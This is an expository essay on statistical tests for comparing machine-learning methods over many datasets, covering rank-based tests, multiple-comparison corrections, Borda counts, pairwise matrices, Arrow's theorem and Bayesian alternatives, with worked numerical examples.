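Halving the critical difference takes four times as many datasets. Many published gaps in average rank are well below the critical difference. When Yue and colleagues compared six methods on 29 UEA datasets, T-Loss led TS-TCC by 0.41, but the critical difference for a comparison of that size is 1.40.

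The researcher would normally stop after the Friedman test failed to reject the null hypothesis, but the Nemenyi test on A and C is instructive. A beats C on all seven datasets, yet the test finds no significant difference between them because their average ranks differ by only 1.00. A is exactly one place ahead of C on every dataset, since B beats both on D1 to D4 and loses to both on D5 to D7.

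The standard error in this formula depends only on the numbers of methods and datasets, so it would be the same if A's lead over C varied widely from one dataset to the next. The gap of 1.00 is 1.87 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.061 even before correcting for several pairs, so the correction does not explain the lack of significance. Counting A's seven wins out of seven gave a p-value of 0.016, which rises only to 0.047 when multiplied by three for the three possible pairs. The Nemenyi test needs 11 datasets to find a steady one-place lead significant when the table has three methods, and 184 when it has ten.

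Demšar's critical difference diagram labels each method at its average rank on a single line, with the best rank on the right. Thick bars join groups of methods that the test does not find significantly different, and a short ruler above the line shows the critical difference. For the invented table, one bar would join all three methods.

Bars can overlap, which makes the diagram easy to misread. Demšar's example compares four versions of C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on 14 datasets. One version uses default settings, two tune a single setting (*m* or *cf*), and the fourth tunes both. Their average ranks are 3.14 for the default, 2.89 with *cf* tuned, 2.00 with *m* tuned and 1.96 with both tuned. At the 0.10 level the critical difference is 1.12, so the default is significantly worse than the two best versions. The version with *cf* tuned shares one bar with the default and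 another with the two best. Demšar warns against concluding that it belongs to both groups, since the groups differ from each other, and the data are insufficient to tell which one it belongs to.

Recent papers draw the same diagram using different tests. *MDL-GBG* (2026) uses the Nemenyi test to compare eight clustering methods on the 18 datasets for which all of them have results, giving a critical difference of 2.47. One version of its new method has the best average rank on all three measures, but the test finds no significant difference between that version and three of the six competing methods on any measure. *Random Feature Pruning for Multi-Class Classification* (2026) uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods at a time. A bar in the diagram may therefore mean different things in different papers.

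*From Uniform to Learned Knots* computes ranks by treating each pairing of a dataset with one of three kinds of neural network as a separate block. This triples *N* and shrinks the critical difference by a factor of 1.7. But results from three networks trained on the same dataset are not independent, so some of the extra precision is probably illusory.

### How often the tests find a difference

Demšar also examined how often each test would find a difference in real results. The experiments used the accuracies of seven classifiers on 40 datasets. The classifiers included several versions of C4.5, two versions of naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier) and a nearest-neighbour method. Demšar drew ten datasets at random, ran the tests on them, and repeated this 1,000 times.

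Researchers usually pick datasets that suit their method, and Demšar imitated this in some draws. In these, a dataset's chance of being chosen was proportional to 1/(1 + e^(−*bd*)), where *d* is one classifier's lead over the other on that dataset and *b* sets the strength of the bias. All datasets were equally likely to be chosen when *b* was 0, but when *b* was 15, a dataset on which the favoured classifier led by ten percentage points was about 4.5 times as likely to be chosen as one on which it trailed by ten.

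Demšar evaluated the paired t-test, the Wilcoxon test and the sign test as ways to compare two classifiers. The sign test uses only the number of wins. The table below gives the number of samples, out of 1,000, in which each test rejected the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level when *b* was 15.

| Pair of classifiers | t-test | Wilcoxon test | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 and C4.5 with *m* tuned | 154 | 521 | 157 |
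| C4.5 and naive Bayes | 178 | 662 | 171 |
| C4.5 with *cf* tuned and nearest neighbours | 167 | 720 | 229 |
| Discretized naive Bayes and nearest neighbours | 981 | 999 | 850 |
| Average over all 21 pairs | 361 | 635 | 310 |

The Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis more often than the t-test for all 21 pairs. The pattern was similar but weaker when all seven classifiers were compared together. The Friedman test rejected more often than ANOVA when the classifiers performed similarly, and about equally often when the biased choice of datasets increased the differences between them. The Nemenyi test also rejected more often than the Tukey test, its counterpart for ANOVA.

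A test that gave too many false alarms would also reject more often and look equally good in this table. Demšar did not measure false alarms, because that would have required artificial data and therefore assumptions about the distributions in question. The argument for ranks is therefore indirect. In theory, the t-test and ANOVA should detect more differences than the rank-based tests when their assumptions hold. Here they detected fewer, which suggests that real score tables break those assumptions. I put more weight on the result for pairs of classifiers than on the one for several, where the gap soon closed.

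The experiments also show how much a test's result depends on which datasets are sampled. When C4.5 was compared with and without tuning *m*, the Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis in 521 of 1,000 samples. Two researchers who each drew ten datasets from the same 40 would therefore have reached the same conclusion only about half the time. Demšar advises using as many suitable datasets as possible, especially when a result is close to the threshold.

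### Corrections that detect more

The Nemenyi test corrects for comparing every pair of methods, which reduces its power unnecessarily if a researcher only wants to know whether a new method beats the existing ones. In the C4.5 example, the Friedman test finds a significant difference at the 0.05 level (F_F is 3.69 against a critical value of 2.85), but the Nemenyi test finds none, because the largest gap in average rank is 1.18 and the critical difference is 1.25. Comparing the three tuned versions only with the default reduces the number of comparisons from six to three.

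Demšar recommends the Holm correction for this. It converts each gap into a p-value, using the same standard error as the Nemenyi test, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With three comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05, and the procedure stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The p-values in the example are 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607, against thresholds of 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. Tuning *m*, alone or together with *cf*, therefore gives a significant improvement, but tuning *cf* alone does not.

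García and Herrera objected that some studies, such as reviews of existing methods, need to compare every pair of methods, and that Demšar offered only the Nemenyi test for this. They describe this test as so conservative that it may find no difference in most experiments. The simplest remedy is to apply the Holm correction to all *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs.

Two further procedures use the logical connections between the hypotheses. With three methods, if A and B differ, C cannot be equal to both, so once a researcher has rejected one of the three hypotheses of equality, at most one of the other two can be true. Shaffer's procedure divides 0.05 by the largest number of hypotheses that could still be true, so its second threshold here is 0.05, where Holm's would be 0.025.

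The Bergmann-Hommel procedure lists every set of hypotheses that could all be true while the rest are false. It retains a hypothesis only if at least one set containing that hypothesis has all its p-values above 0.05 divided by the size of the set. Five methods give 51 such sets and nine give 21,146, so the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of methods.

García and Herrera tried all four procedures on their five classifiers and 30 datasets. Of the ten pairs, the Nemenyi test found four significantly different, Holm five, Shaffer six and Bergmann-Hommel eight. The table below gives adjusted p-values for the four pairs on which the procedures gave different results. These values already allow for the number of comparisons, so a reader can compare each one directly with 0.05. Kernel and CN2 are two of the classifiers.

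| Pair | Unadjusted | Nemenyi | Holm | Shaffer | Bergmann-Hommel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour and Kernel | 0.008 | 0.080 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| Nearest neighbour and naive Bayes | 0.010 | 0.101 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| C4.5 and CN2 | 0.013 | 0.128 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.038 |
| Naive Bayes and CN2 | 0.025 | 0.247 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.038 |

García and Herrera then repeated Demšar's kind of experiment with samples of ten datasets drawn from a set of 50. Bergmann-Hommel again rejected the most hypotheses and the Nemenyi test the fewest. They advise against using the Nemenyi test. They strongly encourage Shaffer's procedure, which is barely harder than Holm's, and reserve Bergmann-Hommel for cases where the differences are small.

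Despite their advice, papers such as *MDL-GBG* still use the Nemenyi test, although *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025) repeats the complaint that it typically lacks power. The more powerful corrections still start from average ranks and the same standard error, so they could not find a significant difference between A and C in the invented table, where the p-value is above 0.05 before any correction.

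### The Borda count

Researchers who compare text embeddings often use ranks in the form of the Borda count, a voting rule in which each dataset is a voter and a method gets one point for every other method it beats on that dataset. In the invented table, A beats B on three datasets and C on seven, so it gets 10 points. B gets 8 points and C gets 3.

With complete results, this always produces the same order as the average rank. A method with rank *r* on a dataset beats *k* − *r* others, so over *N* datasets its total is

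Borda count = *N*(*k* − average rank)

For A, this is 7 × (3 − 1.57), or 10. The relation still holds when methods tie if each tied method gets half a point for the tie. Some versions also give every method an extra point per dataset, which raises all the totals equally and leaves the order unchanged.

Enevoldsen and colleagues rank models by Borda count in MMTEB, citing evidence that it is more robust than the mean for comparing language systems. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) reports that the public MTEB leaderboard also sorts models by Borda count by default.

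The order of models can depend on whether they are ranked by mean score or by Borda points. On the 132 datasets of MMTEB's multilingual benchmark, multilingual-mpnet-base has a lower mean score than multilingual-e5-small (52.0 to 55.5) but more Borda points (830 to 784). A few large losses probably explain this. On the benchmark for Indian languages, mpnet-base trails e5-small by 44.2 to 73.7 at matching sentences with their translations, but leads by 82.0 to 73.8 at classifying pairs of sentences. A 30-point loss lowers a model's mean much more than a narrow loss does, but it reduces the model's Borda points by the same amount if the same number of models score higher.

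Two models can have the same mean score but different ranks. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) reports small models' results on MTEB's English benchmark, along with each model's Borda count rank among leaderboard models of all sizes. GIST-large-Embedding-v0 and mxbai-embed-large-v1 both average 66.3 over datasets and 62.0 over task types, but one ranks 23rd and the other 27th.

*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) varied the ranking scheme and the selection of datasets across five languages and nine kinds of task. Only a small set of large models stayed near the top throughout. The positions of most other models depended on the task or on which datasets were included.

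### What ranks discard

A method drops one place whether it loses by 0.1 points or by 10, provided that no other method finishes in between. In Demšar's C4.5 example, two versions both score 0.975 to three decimals on a dataset of voting records, but one has rank 2 and the other rank 3, presumably because the unrounded scores differ. On a rheumatism dataset, scores of 0.666 and 0.619 are also one rank apart.

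Demšar argues against counting only the differences that are significant on an individual dataset. In his thought experiment, one algorithm beats another on all of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly. Chance could explain any one of the wins, but hardly all of them, so small differences can be good evidence about which method is better. When near-ties really are random, they should favour each method about equally often, so they add noise to the average ranks without consistently helping either one.

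This argument supports treating small differences as evidence of direction, but it doesn't show that a small win is worth as much as a large one. Suppose B had scored 100, 90, 80 and 95 on D1 to D4, beating A by ten points on each. B's mean would rise from 70.0 to 75.1, well above A's 71.4, and most users would surely prefer B. But the ranks on each dataset wouldn't change, so A would still have the better average rank, 1.57 to B's 1.86.

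An average rank also treats a gap of four places the same anywhere in a long table. Painsky points out that the difference between first and fifth often reflects a real advantage, while the difference between 21st and 25th is usually negligible. Where scores are close together, a trivial improvement on one dataset can move a method past several others, and this improves its average rank more than a large gain on another dataset that moves it past only one.

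## Comparing two methods at a time, and whether a third may matter

A method's average rank depends on which other methods are in the table, so a third method can change the order of two others. Without C, the invented table puts B ahead of A. B comes first on D1 to D4 and second on D5 to D7, for an average rank of 1.43, while A averages 1.57. With C included, A still averages 1.57, because C never beats it. But C beats B on D5 to D7, so B drops to third on those datasets and its average rank becomes 1.86. A now leads, although the scores of A and B have not changed.

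A method's rank on a dataset is one more than the number of methods that beat it there. If *w*(X, Y) is the share of datasets on which X beats Y, and there are no ties, the gap in average rank is

rank(A) − rank(B) = [*w*(B, A) − *w*(A, B)] + Σ [*w*(M, A) − *w*(M, B)]

where the sum runs over every other method M. The first bracket compares A and B directly. It equals 4/7 − 3/7, or 0.14, in B's favour. C contributes 0 − 3/7, or −0.43, which reverses the order. A weakened copy of B would have the opposite effect. If it replaced C and scored half a point below B on every dataset, it would beat A on D1 to D4, and B would lead by 1.43 to 2.14.

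For this reason, *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2016) argues against testing pairs of methods on their average ranks. The problem can arise without any intent to cheat, since papers often include cut-down versions of a new method to show that each component helps. Suppose a paper compares a new method with *k* such versions and one rival. On datasets where the rival wins, it finishes one place ahead of the new method, but where the new method wins, its cut-down versions may all beat the rival too, which puts the new method *k* + 1 places ahead. With six cut-down versions, the new method could have the better average rank even if it beat the rival on only one dataset in seven.

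### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili recommend tests that use only the scores of the two methods being compared. The usual choice is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Frank Wilcoxon published in 1945. It compares A and B as follows.

1. Subtract B's score from A's on each dataset. The differences are −1 on D1 to D4, then 10, 2 and 2.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, with 1 for the smallest. The four one-point differences share places 1 to 4, so each gets 2.5. The two-point differences get 5.5 each, and the ten-point difference gets 7.
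3. Add up the ranks in each direction. A's wins total 18 and B's total 10.
4. Compare the smaller total with a critical value from a table. For seven datasets at the 0.05 level, this is 2.

The smaller total is 10, and it would have to be 2 or less to be significant, so the test finds no significant difference. If the two methods were equivalent, each of the seven differences would be as likely to favour A as B, giving 128 equally likely patterns of signs. Of these, 62 give totals at least as uneven as 18 and 10, so the p-value is 62/128, or 0.48.

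When two methods score exactly the same on a dataset, Demšar splits that dataset's rank between them. In one example, C4.5 with *m* tuned beats C4.5 with *m* set to zero on ten of 14 datasets, loses on two and ties on two. The rank totals are 93 and 12, and the difference is significant because the smaller total is below 21, the critical value for 14 datasets. Demšar advises against rounding scores to one or two decimals before the test, because rounding creates ties and makes the test less likely to detect a difference.

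The test is a compromise between averaging scores and counting wins. A's ten-point win on D5 counts 2.8 times as much as a one-point loss, instead of ten times. That still gives A the larger total, although B wins on more datasets.

With more datasets, this could produce a surprising verdict. Suppose the pattern in the invented table were repeated ten times, giving 70 datasets. For large tables, Demšar uses the approximation

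*z* = (*T* − *N*(*N* + 1)/4) / √(*N*(*N* + 1)(2*N* + 1)/24)

where *T* is the smaller total and *N* the number of datasets. Here *T* is 820 and *z* is −2.47, beyond the threshold of −1.96. The test would call A significantly better, although B wins on 40 of the 70 datasets.

This happens because the Wilcoxon test assumes symmetry: if the methods are equivalent, a difference of a given size is equally likely in either direction. Here B's wins are all small and A's are larger, so the test has detected a lopsided distribution, which doesn't mean that A usually wins. The sign test counts only wins and doesn't assume symmetry, and it would find no significant difference in a 40–30 split. But it has much less power. With seven datasets, a method has to win on all of them to reach significance. Benavoli and colleagues would choose between the two tests based on whether symmetry is plausible for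 the data.

### The Holm correction and the number of methods

The p-value from a Wilcoxon test on A and B doesn't change when a researcher adds other methods to the table. But comparing every pair then takes more tests, and each test is another opportunity for a false finding. The Holm correction limits the chance of even one false finding by comparing each p-value, from smallest to largest, with 0.05 divided by the number of hypotheses not yet rejected.

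Three methods make three pairs. A beats C on all seven datasets, so the p-value for that pair is 2/128, or 0.016. The p-values for B against C and for A against B are 0.47 and 0.48. The smallest p-value is below the first threshold of 0.05/3, or 0.0167, so the difference between A and C is significant. The next smallest, 0.47, is above the second threshold of 0.025, so the procedure stops there.

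This rule keeps the risk at or below 5% however many of the hypotheses are true. Suppose five are true. When the procedure reaches the first of them, it has not yet rejected any of the five, so at least five hypotheses remain and the threshold is at most 0.05/5, or 0.01. The chance that at least one of the five has a p-value that low is at most five times 0.01, or 5%. The argument doesn't require the tests to be independent, which matters because every test involving A uses the same scores for A.

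Adding a fourth method to the invented table makes six pairs and lowers the first threshold to 0.05/6, or 0.0083. With seven datasets, the Wilcoxon p-value cannot fall below 0.016, so no pair can pass. A's win over C on all seven datasets is therefore no longer significant, however the fourth method scores.

Adding datasets quickly removes this particular obstacle. A method that wins on every dataset needs eight of them to pass the first threshold in a table of four methods, 11 in a table of ten and 14 in a table of 24. A's win over C would also become significant again if the only comparisons planned from the start were those between A and the other three methods.

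### How often a third method changes the verdict

Benavoli and colleagues constructed an example to show that average ranks can mislead badly. On ten datasets, one method scores 50 and its rival 80, and on ten others the scores are reversed. The two methods perform equally well overall, so any sensible test of them alone gives a p-value of 1. The example then adds three more methods, which all finish between the original two on the first ten datasets. On the other ten, two of them beat both original methods and one loses to both. The average ranks of the first method and its rival become 4 and 2.5. This gap of 1.5 exceeds the threshold of 1.4, so the difference between them is significant in a test on average ranks.

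Including other methods can also hide a real difference between two. In a second example, one method is better than another on about 86% of datasets, and three much stronger methods always beat both. In simulations with 20 datasets, the sign test detected the difference between the first two 94% of the time, whereas the test on average ranks detected it less than 5% of the time. The stronger methods don't change the gap in average rank between the first two, but they multiply its assumed standard error by √5. The better of the two then has to win on all 20 datasets for the difference to be significant.

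That standard error is correct only if all the methods are equivalent. Benavoli and colleagues note that researchers normally compare pairs only after the Friedman test has rejected this assumption. They add that if one method differs and the rest are equivalent, the pairwise test's rate of false findings among the rest may exceed its stated level.

To see whether this matters for real results, they compared seven classifiers on 54 datasets, including naive Bayes and a refinement called hidden naive Bayes. There are ten ways to add two of the other five classifiers to this pair. The test on average ranks found a significant difference between the pair in seven of these sets of four and none in the other three. The Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.0002 in every case, low enough to survive a correction for all 21 pairs of the seven classifiers. However, the result of the average-rank test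 depended on the other classifiers for only four of the 21 pairs. The choice of other classifiers seems to matter mainly for pairs already near the significance threshold.

Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) show in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* that replacing average ranks with the Wilcoxon test only partly solves the problem. They gathered published results for 24 time series classifiers on 108 UCR datasets, leaving out 20 others in the archive, mostly because their series vary in length or have missing values. They then drew the kind of critical difference diagram now common in the field, which places methods by average rank and uses Wilcoxon tests with the Holm correction to decide which to join with bars.

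The second of two diagrams replaces ResNet, a neural network, with STSF, a method that classifies a series from features of its intervals. In the first diagram, InceptionTime, a stronger neural network, is ahead of DrCIF, a stronger interval method, but not significantly. In the second, DrCIF is significantly ahead. Neither method was rerun, and the p-value for comparing them is the same in both diagrams, but the significance threshold is different.

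They did the same with deliberately weakened methods. To imitate a poor version of DrCIF, they took a fixed weighted average of its accuracies and those of a much weaker classifier. They made a poor version of a rival, TS-CHIEF, in the same way. Replacing the weak TS-CHIEF with the weak DrCIF moved the real DrCIF ahead of the real TS-CHIEF and made the difference significant.

The largest demonstration uses a core set of four leading methods: DrCIF, HIVE-COTE 2.0, Hydra and MultiROCKET. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues added each of the 3,876 possible sets of four methods from a pool of 19, and recorded which differences within the core set were significant each time. They found four patterns, which occurred with 123, 1,876, 680 and 1,197 of the added sets, so even the most common pattern occurred less than half the time.

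All these studies compare eight methods, or 28 pairs, so the differences come from how Holm's thresholds adapt to the other p-values, not from the number of tests. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, would have given the same verdicts in all 3,876 studies. However, it rejects fewer hypotheses, and its verdicts would still change if a study included a ninth method.

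### The multi-comparison matrix

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose replacing the diagram with a grid they call the multi-comparison matrix. It has a row and a column for each method, and each cell compares the row's method with the column's. The table below shows half of their example for five classifiers on the 108 datasets. The other half repeats these comparisons with the signs reversed. Each classifier's mean accuracy, in percent, is beside its name.

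| Row against column | ROCKET (85.24) | H-InceptionTime (85.16) | InceptionTime (84.84) | ResNet (82.00) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiROCKET (86.43) | +1.19; 63/10/35; 0.0023 | +1.27; 60/12/36; 0.0149 | +1.60; 65/9/34; 0.0008 | +4.43; 78/6/24; ≤ 0.0001 |
| ROCKET (85.24) | | +0.08; 51/8/49; 0.7452 | +0.41; 58/7/43; 0.1549 | +3.24; 71/3/34; 0.0001 |
| H-InceptionTime (85.16) | | | +0.33; 51/21/36; 0.0489 | +3.16; 72/6/30; ≤ 0.0001 |
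| InceptionTime (84.84) | | | | +2.84; 72/5/31; 0.0001 |

The first figure in a cell is the mean difference in accuracy, here in percentage points. MultiROCKET is 1.19 points more accurate than ROCKET on average. In the original, the cell's colour also shows this difference, with red for a lead and blue for a deficit. The second entry is the win/tie/loss count. MultiROCKET wins on 63 datasets, ties on ten and loses on 35. The last figure is the uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value, and the software prints the whole cell in bold if the p-value is below 0.05.

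None of the three figures in a cell depends on a third method, so the cell stays the same in every study that uses the same results for the two methods. The two methods also keep their order, because the matrix sorts methods by mean score. For a paper that proposes one or two methods, the authors suggest a smaller matrix with the new methods in the rows and the methods they are compared with in the columns.

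In the invented table, the cell for A against B would contain +1.4, 3/0/4 and 0.48, showing that A has the higher mean, that B wins more often, and that the evidence for a difference is weak. A diagram of average ranks would show only that A is 0.29 places ahead.

We can also use the published p-values to check how the results of the Holm correction change with the set of classifiers compared. All five classifiers give ten pairs. The six smallest p-values are below their thresholds. The seventh, 0.0149 for MultiROCKET against H-InceptionTime, is above its threshold of 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so the diagram joins these two methods with a bar.

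The Holm threshold for a pair is 0.05 divided by the number of pairs with p-values at least as large, counting the pair itself. If we delete ROCKET, six pairs remain. The threshold for the same p-value of 0.0149 is now 0.025, so that difference becomes significant. The difference between H-InceptionTime and InceptionTime also becomes significant, because its p-value of 0.0489 is now the largest and only needs to be below 0.05. Deleting ResNet instead changes neither result. ROCKET performs much like the two Inception methods and so adds two large p-values, while ResNet adds none because it is clearly worse than every other method. A researcher can therefore make a difference significant by removing a method that is hard to tell apart from the others.

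### Whether to correct at all

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues would drop the correction. They think it more important to control the risk of error for each pair than for a whole study, and don't see why a false finding should count as worse than a missed one. They also say the correction creates a perverse incentive, because researchers often want to claim that a new method is not significantly worse than the best existing one, and can do so by adding enough methods to the comparison.

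Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues also argue that a proper correction is impossible in practice, because it would have to count every version tried and discarded during development as well as the published methods. And since developers choose algorithms and settings that do well on the benchmark, the scores are hardly a fresh random sample. They therefore treat the p-value as a description of how consistently two methods differ on these datasets, with no implications for new ones. They keep it mainly because leaving it out "would be a step too far for many", and would accept probabilities from a Bayesian test instead.

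Without a correction for multiple comparisons, a matrix for 24 methods would have about 14 of its 276 pairs in bold at the 0.05 level even if no method were really better than another. Demšar warned that lists of such findings make little sense. Benavoli and colleagues also insist on a correction, even though they reject tests on average ranks. Calling the p-values descriptive doesn't help much if those below 0.05 are still in bold, because readers will take bold to mean statistically significant.

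Painsky notes that the number of hypotheses rises with the square of the number of methods, which makes corrections for multiple testing very conservative in large comparisons. The typical result is a few disconnected findings, for example that A is better than C and B is better than E, and a reader can't tell from these which method to use.

Any correction of this kind depends on the other methods, because the chance of at least one false finding depends on how many pairs the researcher tests. Whether to correct should therefore depend on how the researcher chose the pair. Someone who decided in advance to compare MultiROCKET with H-InceptionTime can use the p-value of 0.0149 uncorrected, but someone who scanned 276 cells for the most striking one cannot. The uncorrected p-values are still worth printing, since readers can apply any correction to them but cannot recover them from a diagram's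 bars.

### Pairwise verdicts can form a cycle

Comparing two methods at a time may leave no overall order. The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem for elections in 1785. Suppose three methods, X, Y and Z, finish in the order XYZ on a third of the datasets, YZX on another third and ZXY on the rest. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each on two thirds of the datasets. With 60 datasets, each of these 40–20 results is significant by the sign test, even after the Holm correction. A matrix of pairwise results would show all three correctly, but nobody could pick a best method from the win counts.

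Cycles can also occur with tests that compare two samples without pairing them by dataset. *Success-Odds* (2020), a paper on statistics for comparing groups, illustrates this with three dice. The first tends to beat the second, the second tends to beat the third, and the third tends to beat the first, each with a probability of about 57% when ties count as half. Comparing each die with a mixture of all three removes the cycle and shows them to be equal. Average ranks avoid cycles in a similar way, by comparing each method with all the methods in the comparison, but the result then depends on which methods are included.

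It is hard to say how common cycles are among datasets, but there is evidence from a related problem. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of language models on each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, by majority vote over measures such as accuracy, response time and answer length. On formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by two measures to one, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. A search through combinations of models and measures found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

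Because that search was designed to find cycles, its results overstate how often a typical comparison would produce one. Across a large set of chosen and random combinations of three to five models, about 94% of the majority votes gave a consistent order, compared with 67% for random rankings. The figure was 100% with three measures of accuracy, but 81% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Cycles occur only when rankings disagree in a particular way, so they are probably rare among datasets that mostly rank methods alike and more likely in a collection that mixes tasks such as search and classification.

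Average ranks also had a problem on the same data, because adding one model reversed the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects. In world history, Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 models already in the comparison, but adding it moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

When there is a cycle, *Beyond Arrow* suggests first checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, it suggests taking the smallest group in which each model beats every model outside the group. The reader can then choose from this shortlist using a further criterion, such as accuracy.

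Ranking by pairwise majority resists manipulation through the choice of rivals, but it can still be easy to manipulate through the choice of training data. A model that comes first on just over half of the datasets beats every rival, however badly it does on the rest. In the study of rigged leaderboards by Gordienko and colleagues, the median developer would have to train on only 12 of the 24 BIG-Bench Hard tasks to top a ranking by pairwise majority, far fewer than to top one based on average win rates.

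### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that these difficulties are not peculiar to the voting rules people happen to have tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions on a rule that combines individual rankings into a collective one. With datasets as voters and methods as candidates, they are:

- **Unrestricted domain:** The rule gives a result for every possible set of rankings.
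- **Ordering:** The result is always a ranking from best to worst, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
- **Unanimity:** If X beats Y on every dataset, X ranks above Y overall.
- **No dictator:** There is no dataset whose winner in each pair always ranks higher overall, regardless of the other datasets.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** The overall order of X and Y depends only on which of them ranks higher on each dataset.

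By Arrow's theorem, no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are three or more methods. Average ranks fail independence, as the invented table shows. Pairwise majority satisfies independence but fails ordering, because it can produce Condorcet's cycle. Always using one dataset's ranking satisfies every condition except the ban on dictators.

One option is to give up the first condition. Pairwise majority never produces a cycle if the number of voters is odd and their rankings are single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if the candidates can be lined up so that each voter's preference declines steadily on either side of a favourite. For example, methods might line up from simplest to most flexible, with those near the simple end doing best on small datasets and those near the flexible end doing best on large ones. A researcher can check a published table for this pattern but cannot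 guarantee that the next dataset will fit it.

Zhang and Hardt adapt the theorem to benchmarks and show that it applies to any leaderboard that uses only the order of models on each task. HELM, a collection of language tasks, ranks models by their average win rate. Zhang and Hardt first ranked only the most accurate fifth of its models, then added the rest. This changed the order of the top models, even though their order relative to each other on each task stayed the same. In the benchmarks they studied, rankings were more sensitive to irrelevant changes when the tasks disagreed more. If every dataset ranked the methods identically, a third method could not change the order of the other two, but testing on more than one dataset would then add little.

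Arrow's theorem is about orderings because Arrow saw no meaningful way to add one person's strength of preference to another's. A score table also records the size of each gap between methods. The mean uses those sizes, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The mean also satisfies the natural counterparts of all five conditions. It works for any complete table and never produces a cycle, since A's lead over C is its lead over B plus B's lead over C. If one method wins on every dataset, it has the higher mean, and a large enough difference elsewhere can outweigh any single dataset. The order of two methods depends only on their own scores. But averaging makes sense only if a point on one dataset is worth the same as a point on another, and Arrow refused to make the corresponding assumption about people. A dataset with much larger differences than the rest can be close to a dictator in practice.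 Z-scores and normalized scores reduce that danger, but they bring back the dependence on other methods.

This makes the multi-comparison matrix's use of mean scores easier to defend. Any list of methods needs some order, and Arrow's theorem rules out a satisfactory one based on rankings alone. If the order of two methods is not to depend on a third, the mean is a reasonable default for accuracies, though not for errors with no upper limit. Readers who think accuracies on different datasets are not comparable may still object, since the matrix orders its rows by the mean and shows it at the top of every cell. Geoffrey Webb, whose doubts about averaging error rates Demšar quoted, is a co-author of the matrix.

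### Whether a third method is really irrelevant

The name of Arrow's last condition makes it sound more obvious than it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist Gerry Mackie objects that an alternative can be irrelevant in Arrow's sense but relevant in the ordinary one. In the 2000 US presidential election, for example, the condition would require the collective preference between Bush and Gore not to depend on how voters ranked Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot.

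Adding a third method to a ranking can give some information about the size of the gap between the other two. C finishes between A and B on D5, D6 and D7, where A wins by 10, 2 and 2 points, but never on D1 to D4, where B wins by one point. Someone who saw only the ranks could infer that A's wins were probably larger, so the shift in A's favour when C is added is not pure noise.

This defence works best when the other methods are numerous, varied and chosen by someone with no stake in the result. It fails for the copy of B that scores half a point lower, because that copy would finish between the two on D1 to D4 and make B's one-point wins look large. Anyone who has the scores can also calculate each gap directly, without using other methods to judge its size.

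A third method does matter for some questions, though. Painsky wants to estimate which method in a group is most likely to come first on the next dataset. The answer depends on the whole group, since a new method can take first places from one method and not from another. In the invented table, a new method that scored 95 on D1 to D4 and 30 elsewhere would take all of B's first places and none of A's. That should matter to a user choosing among all four methods, but not to one who can run only A or B.

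## Reporting probabilities and sizes of difference instead of significance

The Wilcoxon test on A and B in the invented table gives a p-value of 0.48. A reader can't tell from that number how likely A is to be better, how much better it might be, or whether the two methods are practically the same. In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) argue that researchers should abandon significance tests for such comparisons and instead calculate the probabilities they want to know. Demšar, whose critical difference diagram had helped make the tests standard, is one of the paper's four authors.

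### What a p-value leaves out

Researchers calculate a p-value by assuming that the two methods are equal, so it can't be the probability that they are. Significance tests don't use a prior, which describes how plausible each possible difference was before the experiment. Researchers need one to calculate the probability that the methods are equal or that one is better.

Benavoli and colleagues also object that two different classifiers practically never have exactly the same accuracy. The null hypothesis is therefore practically always false, and a researcher with enough data can reject it however trivial the difference. If one method beats another by 0.01 points on every dataset, six datasets are enough for significance, because the p-value is 2/64, or 0.03. Many small wins are still good evidence that one method is better, as Demšar argued earlier, but they don't show that the difference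 is large enough to matter.

More results from the same data can have a similar effect. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes with AODE, a refinement of it, on a dataset of hepatitis patients. They used cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part a model trained on the other nine. They repeated this with ten different splits, which gave 100 differences in accuracy. The p-value was 0.077 with 15 of these differences and 0.048 with all 100, although the mean difference was only 0.2 points.

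The p-value also depends on what the researcher planned to do. Suppose a method wins on six datasets and loses on the seventh. If the researcher planned to use seven datasets, the one-sided p-value is 8/128, or 0.063. If the researcher planned to stop at the first loss, the p-value is the probability of winning at least six times in a row, which is 1/64, or 0.016. The scores are the same in both cases, but only the second result is significant at the 0.05 level.

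### The Bayesian signed-rank test

Benavoli and colleagues recommend a Bayesian counterpart of the Wilcoxon test. For A and B, it works as follows.

1. Take the same seven differences as in the Wilcoxon test (−1 four times, then 10, 2 and 2) and add an artificial difference of zero to represent the prior.
2. Choose a region of practical equivalence, a band of differences too small to matter. For classification, they suggest one percentage point either way.
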